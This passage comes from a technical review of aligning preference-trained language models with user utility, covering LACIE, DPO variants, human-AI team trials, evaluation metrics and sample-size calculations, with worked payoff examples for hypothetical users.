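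Amin and colleagues argue that one model can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They prove this for a simple kind of classifier, where a change that brings it closer to people's judgements in one region can make it less accurate in the other. A large language model can treat the two kinds of case very differently, so the proof doesn't establish that it faces as severe a trade-off.

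The switching system shows the answer of whichever of its two specialist models is more confident, so it needs no information about how the person feels. The test used images of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. Simulated people, who were 65.1% accurate on their own, made the final decisions.

| AI system | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
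|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of 9% and 6%. In absolute terms, switching raised team accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the standard model and 4.2 over the single model trained for the team. People working with only the agreeing specialist did worse than they would have alone.

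The switching system was also far more accurate than the others, by almost 13 points over the standard model, so some of the team's gain could come from better answers rather than greater trust. If people had accepted every answer, the team would have scored 7.5 points higher. Amin and colleagues stopped training each model early to leave people something to contribute, so we can't tell whether agreeing would help as much with a fully trained model.

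### Partners who change the suggestion

So far the person has either followed the advice or ignored it, but in a conversation people can also misunderstand advice or adopt only part of it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives an example based on a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and a group must choose the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

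Suppose a group has chosen to turn over A and 4, and an assistant suggests turning over the odd number, 7. The group may add 7 to its choice and still turn over 4 unnecessarily. A message that also explained why 4 is irrelevant might work better. Both messages are correct, so their ranking depends on what the group is likely to do with them.

Nath and colleagues describe this with a decision model in which other people can alter an action before it takes effect. If the assistant suggests $a'$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi^I(a' \mid s)$, and its partners turn that suggestion into $a$ with probability $\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$, then the chance that $a$ is what actually happens is

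$$P_A(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

They prove that DPO finds the best policy only when partners leave suggestions unchanged. The ordinary DPO loss has no term for $\pi^C$.

Nath and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3-8B to help groups reconsider their reasoning. Language models played the group members. In one condition they responded as they liked, and in the other they were told to acknowledge the advice but not use it in their next step.

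With the DPO-trained assistant, groups solved the card puzzle completely 41.8% of the time in the first condition and 42.8% in the second, while the partial-credit score fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. With an assistant trained using FAAF, the researchers' own method, complete solutions rose from 48.5% to 52.6% and the partial-credit score hardly changed.

This is only weak evidence that altered suggestions are a serious problem for DPO. Losing a mathematical guarantee doesn't imply losing much performance, and the share of complete solutions didn't fall. FAAF did better in both conditions, but its training loss also lacks a term for how partners alter suggestions. It gives extra weight to what the group disagrees about, which may explain its advantage. The study also included no human partners, and people might misread advice in ways that language models don't.

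### Ranking outcomes and ranking answers

Two claims are easy to confuse here. One is that the user should decide which final outcomes are better. The other is that the model should prefer whichever answers the user would rank highest. Designers can accept the first and reject the second. If $U(o)$ is what outcome $o$ is worth to the user and $P(o \mid y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ leads to it, the value of the answer is

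$$V(y) = \sum_o P(o \mid y)\,U(o)$$

Users have a strong claim to set $U$, at least when the consequences fall mainly on them, but a weaker claim to know $P$, which includes their own mistakes. Planorama's users couldn't reliably predict which plan would help them. A user who wants the fastest route is right about $U$ even if a shortlist containing the second-fastest route would lead them to the wrong choice.

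LACIE already has this structure, with the designers' ordering standing in for $U$ and the simulated listener's reaction for $P$. Replacing the whole method with users' votes on answers would remove the designers' guess about $U$ but make training depend on how well users forecast $P$.

The same kind of answer can be best for one partner and bad for another. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the agent decided which figure moved. Three capable models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, almost always moved their own figure first when the person's route was no shorter than their own. When it was shorter, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. The only human players were four of the researchers, but the example still shows that ranking "I'll move" against "you move" requires knowing where the two figures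 are.

Designers can also get $P$ wrong, for example by inflating a model's confidence for people who already trust it too much. If designers have little evidence about how people will respond, the user's own ranking of answers may be the safer target.

If $U$ counts only right and wrong results, it would also justify methods that many users would object to, such as inflating confidence or repeating people's mistakes to keep their trust. Designers could test whether users still accept a method once they know about it. Some people would probably welcome a shortlist that leaves out an option they often choose by mistake. Inflated confidence is less likely to pass this test, because a user who learns that "80%" means 60% will correct for it, and the benefit will disappear.

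## Which evaluations can reveal the gap?

Designers can start looking for a gap between their ordering and user utility without running a trial. The easiest test is to reanalyse decisions people have already made, and the most demanding is to follow users for weeks or months.

| Test | What designers need | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score old decisions | Counts of accepted and rejected answers | Users whose payoffs favour a different model |
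| Ask users for rankings | A survey | An ordering that users don't share |
| Swap the listener | Another simulator, or people | A gain that depends on one listener |
| Run a randomised trial | People working alone and with each model | A team that does worse than one of its members |
| Follow users over time | Repeated sessions | Changes in trust and skill |

### Re-scoring old decisions

In the study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, workers accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones from the base model, and rejected 16 replies. With the trained model, they accepted 30 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and rejected 31 replies. Anyone can rescore these decisions using a particular user's payoffs.

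The next table does this for the pharmacist (A), the quiz contestant (B) and the traveller (C). An accepted right answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong one loses *w*, and a rejected answer is worth *s*, the expected payoff from doing the task alone. For A with the base model, the mean payoff is (31 − 32 × 4 + 16 × 0.4)/79 = −1.15. The last two columns show what each user would get by ignoring the workers' decisions and treating every LACIE reply the same way. All the calculations are original to this reference.

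| Payoffs | Base model | LACIE model | Reject every reply | Accept every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACIE's scoring table | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| A | −1.15 | −0.33 | 0.40 | −1.63 |
| B | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.24 | −0.27 | −1.10 | −0.05 |

LACIE training helps A a great deal and B slightly, while C does a little better with the base model. Only A's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. If every decision were independent, rough 95% intervals for the gain from LACIE would be 0.14 to 1.50 for A, −0.22 to 0.34 for B and −0.35 to 0.28 for C. So C's result shows that the choice of model can depend on the payoffs, but not that the base model is better for people like C.

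The choice also reverses only for extreme users. When *w* is 1, the LACIE model is better for everyone whose *s* is above about −0.92. A user with the same effort as B and C meets this condition if they are right at least 14% of the time when working alone.

The last two columns are less favourable to both models. The workers' decisions beat both simple policies under LACIE's own scoring, but under each of the other payoffs one of the simple policies does better. A would do best to look up every dose, and B and C would do best to accept everything.

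This comparison assumes that A, B and C would have accepted the same replies as the workers, which is unlikely. The workers had explicit instructions to use a 50% cutoff and to prefer false rejections to false accepts. A real pharmacist would reject many more replies, so re-scoring can reveal a mistake about payoffs but not how people with those payoffs would behave. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also chose 20 questions from each of five levels of the simulated listener's score, so hesitant and confident replies probably appeared in different proportions than they would in ordinary use.

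### Why metrics can improve while payoffs fall

In LACIE's results with a simulated listener, training improved AUROC, calibration error and precision but could still have lowered B's payoff. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for Mistral-7B imply that, out of 1,000 questions, the listener accepted about 418 right and 328 wrong answers before training, and about 248 right and 111 wrong ones afterwards. If B does the task alone whenever the listener rejects a reply or the model abstains, B's mean payoff falls from about −0.06 to −0.25 by this reference's calculation.

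AUROC depends only on the order of the listener's scores. If every right answer scored 0.6 and every wrong one 0.3, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a listener with a cutoff of 0.66 would reject everything. B could use the better separation by choosing a lower cutoff. Even then, a higher AUROC might not help, because AUROC averages over all cutoffs and can rise while performance gets worse at the one that suits a particular user.

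Calibration error has a different weakness, which is that a model with a lower error can be less useful to A. Suppose a model sounds completely sure of half its answers, of which 95% are right, and 30% sure of the other half, of which 25% are right. Its calibration error is 5 points. A accepts the confident half and looks up the rest, for a mean payoff of 0.575. A second model is right equally often but sounds 60% sure of every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but A has to look up every dose, for a mean payoff of 0.40.

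Win rate gives every comparison the same weight, however much depends on the answer. For example, an old model might answer 100 dosage questions correctly in clumsy prose, while a new model answers 90 of them more clearly and gives a confident wrong dose for the other 10. A judge who spots every error would still give the new model a win rate of 90%. But if A accepts every answer, switching to the new model lowers A's mean payoff from 1 to 0.5. Judges who miss errors make the problem worse, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where training on people's votes made wrong answers more convincing.

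A more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse, as happened in a user study that Nalisnick and colleagues mention. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for combining several predictors with calibrated confidence can guarantee a result at least as good as the worst predictor's.

A metric called "utility" can have the same problem. In the classifier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the expected payoff often rose while the realised payoff fell. They note that expected payoffs are useful when real outcomes arrive too late to measure or when there is no clear right answer. But an expected payoff calculated from the model's own confidence is only as reliable as that confidence, so designers should measure the realised payoff whenever they can.

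### Asking users to rank the outcomes

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed workers a ranking of outcomes but didn't ask them for their own. A designer could ask the intended users to rank the outcomes, as long as the questions describe what happens next. Users may rank "You reject a wrong answer", which sounds like a success, differently from "You reject a wrong answer and still have to find your platform".

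The simplest measure of how well two rankings match is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that both put in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation also takes reversals into account. One version that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ is the number that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of ties in each ranking. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

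Four outcomes make six pairs. The table compares LACIE's ordering with the rankings implied by the three users' payoffs.

| User | Same order | Opposite order | Tied in one ranking only | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The survey would identify C, whose ranking has no overall correlation with LACIE's. It would not distinguish A from B, who rank the outcomes identically but have acceptance thresholds of 88% and 20%.

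One extra question would separate them: how likely would an answer have to be right before you used it instead of doing the task yourself? Call the reply $t$. At that point the user is indifferent, so the two possible regrets must balance:

$$\frac{\text{regret of a false accept}}{\text{regret of a false reject}} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, for A and 0.25 for B. A reply above 50% supports treating a false accept as the worse mistake, as LACIE does, and a reply below 50% contradicts this. But people may find the question hard to answer, and a pharmacist who says "90%" in a survey might accept less certain answers when busy.

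Low agreement between the proxy and users' replies may reflect users' inconsistency rather than a wrong ordering. Designers can measure this inconsistency by repeating some comparisons a week or so later. Suppose each user has a stable preference but mistakenly gives the opposite reply with probability $q$ each time. Their two replies to a repeated comparison will match with probability $(1-q)^2 + q^2$. If this is 80%, $q$ is about 11%, and even a perfect proxy would match only about 89% of their replies.

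If the proxy matches 75% of the replies, correcting for slips implies that it matches about 82% of users' stable preferences. The ordering itself then seems to be wrong on about 18% of comparisons, not the 25% that designers would infer if they ignored inconsistency. The correction assumes that slips are equally common on every comparison, but people probably slip more often when they hardly care which outcome they get.

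The same measures work for rankings of answers. If users agree with the designers about outcomes but not about answers, the two groups probably disagree about what results the answers will lead to. The users may be wrong about this, as Planorama's users often were.

### Swapping the listener

Whether LACIE training helps B can depend on the listener. Training lowered B's mean payoff by about 0.19 with the simulated listener and raised it by about 0.06 with the human workers. Both calculations used the same models and payoffs, although the human study used fewer questions. A designer who had only the simulated results might have kept B on the base model.

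Two simulators can share the same errors, so replacing the simulator with people is the stronger check. The most useful evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people in the UK descriptions of ten medical problems and asked what kind of care each problem needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They then ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

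Simulated patients chose the right kind of care 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while people did so less than 35% of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. How often they named a relevant condition didn't predict at all which problems people would find hard.

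Fitting a simulator to human data helps, as it did for the writing assistants. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recorded people using a chatbot to answer exam questions, then fine-tuned a simulated user on some of the conversations. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions the simulator hadn't seen in training. The training data came from the same kind of task, so designers with a new task would need to collect some human data first.

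Swapping the listener can show that a result is fragile. If the result holds with a different listener, designers still don't know whether the payoffs they used are right.

### Testing the person and the model together

A randomised trial measures what the team achieves. Some participants work alone and others work with one of the models, and the model also does the same tasks by itself. Designers need the results from people working alone to tell whether the model helps at all, and the model-alone results to tell whether people are getting the most out of its answers.

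Bean and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 people and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Given the full description of each problem, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right care about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

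The transcripts help explain why people did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many people then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. People were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

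Neither failure would appear in LACIE's test, where the question reaches the model intact and the listener sees one answer.

Scores on a standard exam didn't predict these problems either. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding medical problem right.

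The trial used written cases instead of real illnesses, and its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it's unclear whether users would benefit. The study also measured accuracy rather than payoff. Its cases included a brain haemorrhage and a common cold. Staying at home with the haemorrhage and calling an ambulance for the cold each count as one wrong answer, although the researchers separately reported how often people under- and overestimated the urgency. To turn the results into user utility, someone would have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

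### Do benchmarks at least rank models correctly?

Benchmarks may overstate how well people do with a model but still show which model is better. Chang and colleagues tested this with 396 maths, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exams. They compared people alone, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B alone, and people chatting with either model. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer.

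GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama model by an average of 25 percentage points when each worked alone. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people worked with the models, and to 5 points when people had to try the question themselves first. This was partly because people sometimes caught the models' mistakes, and the Llama model made more of them. People's questions were also less clear than the benchmark's, which can lower both models' accuracy.

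The benchmark identified the better model overall but greatly exaggerated its advantage. It was much less informative about individual questions, where the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by sampling noise, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Even a formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

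The benchmark's answer format also mattered. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, and scores from that method differed from the team's accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely cut the error to 10 points. A designer who can't run a trial should at least test the model in the form that users see.

### The better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

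The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the system was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the AI system 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers used the same set-up to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system's advice.

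This matters for LACIE because its intended users don't know the answer, and teams with such users tend to make poor use of a good model's answers. Showing people the AI system's confidence also made no significant difference across the experiments, though this result compares showing confidence with not showing it, and many of the displays may have been badly calibrated.

Most of those experiments predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), found much the same pattern, with human-AI teams showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include the comparison with AI alone, so most studies in this field can't show whether the person adds anything. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers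 at each step, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

Neither analysis proves that users would be better off handing everything to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that combining speed, accuracy and creative quality into one scale doesn't make them equally valuable. In some fields, the law also requires a person to decide.

Acceptance rates can't replace these comparisons. In the maze game studied by Li and colleagues, the weakest model, Command R, handed most of its turns to the human player whether or not the human was closer to the goal. This looked cooperative, but Command R finished only 22% of the mazes when it played alone, so it may have been passing on work it couldn't do. The share of turns it handed over wouldn't have distinguished good teamwork from weakness.

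A trial should therefore record whether the final result was right, how harmful each kind of error is, how long the task took and whether the person accepted the answer. Extra time can cancel a gain in accuracy. When *w* is 1, raising the team's accuracy by 5 percentage points is worth 0.10 per task. If the extra time spent reading the new model's answers reduces utility by more than 0.10 per task, the user is worse off.

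### Where a team loses payoff

Guo and colleagues' method can help designers see why a team does badly by comparing it with two imaginary decision-makers. The first always follows either the person or the model, whichever is better overall, and its expected payoff is the baseline, $R_0$. The second sees both answers and all the available information, then follows the answer more likely to pay off. Its expected payoff is the benchmark, $R$. The difference between $R$ and $R_0$ is the most that careful teamwork could add.

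The observed team has a payoff of $B$. Let $R_m$ be the best possible payoff for someone who follows the model as often as the team did but chooses the right occasions. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

In an invented case, a person and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth 1 point. The model is right on 45 of the 50 familiar questions but only 15 of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the model scores 60, the baseline. Following the model on the familiar questions and the person on the unusual ones scores 80, so teamwork could add 20 points.

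Suppose the person follows the model on 45 familiar questions and 25 unusual ones, and scores 66 on average. Following the model 70 times is too often. The best possible score when following it that often is 72, so the reliance loss is 8 of the 20 points, or 40%. The other 6 points, or 30%, are discrimination loss, because the person ignored the model on some familiar questions and followed it on unusual ones instead. Telling the person to be more sceptical might reduce the reliance loss, but reducing the discrimination loss would require clearer signs of which answers are doubtful.

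Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on it, but that this caused very little of the lost payoff, most of which came from following the system on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the system was so much better than the people. No design could have shown much benefit from teamwork, so a null result would not have shown whether the answers were well phrased.

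The method requires each person's own answer before they see the model's, and the ChatBench results suggest that asking for it may change how people use the model. To address this, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer first or go straight to the chatbot, which lets researchers compare the two.

### How many decisions does a trial need?

Suppose designers hope that a new model will raise the team's accuracy from 60% to 65%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, gives the number of independent decisions in each group:

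$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4675}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}470$$

Halving the difference to 2.5 points would require about four times as many.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, since some people are more trusting or more skilled than others. If each person makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, designers should multiply the total by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Asking each person for more decisions means recruiting fewer people but collecting more decisions overall. With a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 1,540 decisions by 770 people if each person makes two, or about 2,860 decisions by 143 people if each makes 20.

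Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group, with at most two from each person. By the same formula, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in how often people chose the right care, so their finding of no significant difference does not rule out a benefit or harm of several points. They also used only ten medical problems, and adding participants would make the result for those ten more precise without showing whether it holds for others.

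Measuring payoffs can require larger samples than measuring accuracy, because a few large losses dominate the average. This makes trials hardest to run for the users who have the most to lose. In the re-scored LACIE decisions, A's payoffs vary far more than B's, so to detect a change of 0.2 in mean payoff, designers would need about 1,850 decisions with each model for A and about 310 for B, again assuming independence.

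### Following users over repeated sessions

Even in a large trial, each person usually takes part only once, so the analysis treats their skill and trust as fixed. Earlier experiments suggest that both can change. A few misleading answers made people bet less successfully afterwards, and practising fractions with an assistant left people worse at doing them without it.

To measure such changes, researchers would assign each person to one model for the whole study and include some sessions without it to test whether *h*, the chance of being right alone, has changed. If *h* falls by 5 percentage points and *w* is 1, each task done alone loses 0.10 in value. For someone who does one task in five without the model, this loss cancels an advantage of 0.025 on each of the other four. Most single-session trials would fail to detect a difference that small.

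Users can also get more from a model over time. Roughly half of the trained LACIE model's answers that the simulated listener rejected were right, so B loses a lot by rejecting them at first. After a few weeks, B might learn that this model's answers are worth trying even when it says "I'm not sure", and recover most of the loss. This depends on B finding out which answers were right, so researchers should give participants only the feedback they would get in real use.

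People who dislike a model may stop using it, which leaves a more satisfied group to fill in the final survey. Bean and colleagues checked for uneven dropout in their single-session study. Between 20 and 30 people left each group after completing the opening survey, with no sign that the model they used affected dropout. Over several months, dropout could easily be higher and less even.

Long studies are still scarce. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' follow-up can't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. By the time a long study is published, few people may still use the model it tested. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, even though their study had only one session per person.

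## How can the training pairs be brought closer to user utility?

When an evaluation shows that a model serves its users badly, the right fix depends on the cause. A more realistic simulated listener won't help a pharmacist much if the training pairs still give a fatal dosing error the same weight as a clumsy sentence. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the faults described so far, but each remedy tends to correct only one.

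### Putting the amounts back

One way to give the DPO loss the missing amounts is to replace the fixed label on a pair with a probability. Let $\Delta U$ be the difference in utility between the two answers, and let $q = \sigma(\Delta U)$ be the probability that the better one wins. The loss on the pair becomes

$$\ell = -q \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

where $m$ is again the lead that the better answer has gained since training began. This loss is lowest when $\beta m = \Delta U$, so training stops widening the lead once it matches the gap in utility.

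For the pharmacist (A), an accepted right answer is worth 1, a rejected answer 0.4 and an accepted wrong answer −4. An accepted right answer is therefore worth 5 more than an accepted wrong one and 0.6 more than a rejected right one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ideal training would multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by about 22,000 in the first kind of pair and by 3.3 in the second. With fixed labels, the ideal ratio is infinite for both.

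*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) starts from numerical utilities like these, mainly for mathematics. For each of 450 problems, a model wrote eight solutions using different strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged each solution's correctness, efficiency and coherence and gave it a utility between 0 and 1. Sound reasoning with one arithmetic slip might score 0.5, while a hopeless attempt might score 0.2. Labels based only on the final answer would treat both the same.

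Training had two stages. The first paired the best of the eight solutions with each of the others, to teach the model which strategy suits a problem. The second paired solutions that used the same strategy, including some with nearly equal scores.

Mohsin and colleagues prove that training makes differences in the model's implicit reward equal differences in utility, assuming that the better solution wins with probability $q$. But in the pairs they describe, the higher-scoring solution always wins, and the loss they give is the ordinary DPO loss. The sizes of the utility differences therefore seem to matter mainly for choosing which pairs to include. The learned reward did track the judge's utilities closely ($R^2 = 0.97$), but the proof doesn't explain why it would when the higher-scoring solution always wins.

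An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 64.2% of the DeepMath test problems before training, 65.3% after DPO with binary labels and 69.8% after the new method. On HARDMath2, it solved 42.1%, 43.2% and 48.7%. The improvement can't be attributed to the numerical utilities alone, because the new method also changed the strategies, repaired weak solutions and split the training into stages.

These utilities come from a model judge, so they are another proxy. Their correlation with correctness was high (0.85), but that doesn't show how much a nearly right solution is worth to a user. A student might learn a lot from a solution with an arithmetic slip, while an engineer who copies its final number could be better off with no answer.

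### Telling the model what a mistake costs

No single set of utilities would suit both the pharmacist and the quiz contestant (B). Designers could instead state the stakes in the prompt and train the model to answer or abstain accordingly. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose something similar for evaluations, with instructions that state a confidence target $t$. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$.

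Designers can ask users for their acceptance threshold in a survey and use it as the target. The penalty is then the ratio of the user's two regrets, about 7.3 for A and 0.25 for B.

For both A and B, a right answer beats "I don't know", and "I don't know" beats a wrong answer. The preference pairs therefore have the same labels whatever the penalty, so the model can learn to treat the two users differently only from the weights on the pairs.

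Suppose a model is equally sure of many answers, and a share $p$ of them are right. Designers could weight each pair by the regret of the mistake it discourages, which is $1-s$ for withholding a right answer and $s+w$ for giving a wrong one. The weighted share of pairs in favour of answering is then

$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(s+w)}$$

$\alpha$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is above the user's own threshold, $(s+w)/(1+w)$. If 80% of the answers are right, $\alpha$ is 0.35 for A and 0.94 for B. With the penalty in the prompt, training would make the model more likely to withhold these answers from A and give them to B. The traveller (C) would need different labels, because even a wrong answer is better than C's own attempt.

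This remedy depends on the model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. It also takes a choice away from the user. A would do best to check an answer that is 75% likely to be right, but can't if the model withholds it.

### Fitting the listener to recorded decisions

LACIE's simulated listener was a prompted model with an arbitrary cutoff. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a simulator to real decisions. People read short Reddit posts and judged whether a person or GPT-5.4 had written them. Each post appeared above a list of hints written by a language model, such as "Look for run-on sentences". The hints pointed out features of the text but never included a verdict.

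The first stage collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator, made of five small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, to predict how likely people were to choose "AI" for a given post and set of hints. On posts it hadn't seen, the simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions. Always predicting the majority's choice would have reached only about 73%, because people often disagreed. Without the hints as input, the simulator's accuracy dropped to 60.8%, so it had learned something about how hints affect people.

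Shu and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.6 27B to write new hints. Let $q$ be the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader decides correctly. The reward was $1 + \log q$, with a floor of −5, minus penalties for length and for drifting from the original model.

After training, they recruited 693 people and randomly assigned each to receive hints from one of four models. The posts were all new. The participants came from the same population as before, and a few could have taken part in both stages because the site identified people only by a browser token. The table gives accuracy, statistically adjusted for differences between posts and participants.

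| What the training rewarded | Posts by people | Posts by AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the simulator fitted to people | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by a simulator fitted to a language model's choices | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Hints that a model judge preferred (DPO) | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

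The gain therefore also appeared with people recruited after training. The first two rows are especially useful to compare because their methods differed only in whose decisions the simulator imitated. A language model playing the reader had identified 76.4% of the posts correctly, so it was a poor substitute for readers whose accuracy was close to chance.

No group judged the posts without hints, so the study doesn't establish how much the best hints helped compared with none. The hints can also suggest a verdict. For an AI-written post containing "pumped but pretty nervous too", one hint might call the phrase neatly balanced, which suggests AI, and another might call it informal, which suggests a person. Training rewards whichever wording leads readers to the right choice. Participants may therefore have learned to follow the model's opinion without getting better at judging posts.

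If the aim is for people to follow the model, a plain verdict might work better than a hint. The model that Shu and colleagues trained on its own verdicts was 85.7% accurate on test posts, far more accurate than people were with any of the hints.

The logarithm in the reward makes it a slightly imperfect proxy for utility. Suppose the model can identify the author of a certain kind of post two thirds of the time. Strong hints would lead 95% of readers to the right choice when the model is right and 5% when it is wrong, for an average accuracy of 65%. Vague hints would leave accuracy at 50%. But the vague hints would earn a higher average reward, 0.31 against −0.03, because the logarithm heavily penalises the cases where strong hints mislead readers. Shu and colleagues suggest comparing their reward with direct training on predicted utility.

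The same approach could produce preference pairs for a method like LACIE. Designers would record which replies the intended users accept, fit a simulator to those decisions and rank replies by their expected payoff. A right answer that 70% of people like B accept is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 0.52 to them on average, while a wrong answer accepted as often is worth −0.88. Shu and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake equally, but their framework allows other payoffs.

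Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had earlier rewarded a model for the forecasts that readers could make from its text. After reading a passage, a simulated reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is high when the right answer gets a high probability. An advantage over rewarding a single decision is that readers can use the same forecast differently. If a passage leads readers to accurately estimate a 75% chance that an answer is right, B can act on the answer and A can check it first. A simulator with one fixed cutoff could represent only one of these choices.

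### Rewarding what the decision-maker lacks

Even a correct and well-phrased answer adds nothing if the user already knows what it says. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model to point out information that an existing recommendation missed. For example, a doctor might have a long written report and a vision model's estimate of heart trouble from a chest X-ray. The trained model reads both and lists findings from the report that should change the decision.

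Let $z$ be the recommendation, $s$ the listed findings (not the payoff $s$ used elsewhere), $d$ the decision and $y$ the truth. The value of the findings is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,y) \mid z, s]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,y) \mid z]\Big]$$

The first term is the best average payoff someone can get with both the recommendation and the findings, and the second is the best they can get with the recommendation alone.

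Suppose a recommendation on whether to remove a post is right 75% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time in the one fifth of cases where the author is quoting someone else. A moderator who notices the quotation can reverse the recommendation in those cases and be right 83% of the time, so pointing out the quotation can add 8 percentage points of accuracy. A finding that only repeats the reasons for the recommendation does not improve the moderator's accuracy, however well it predicts the truth.

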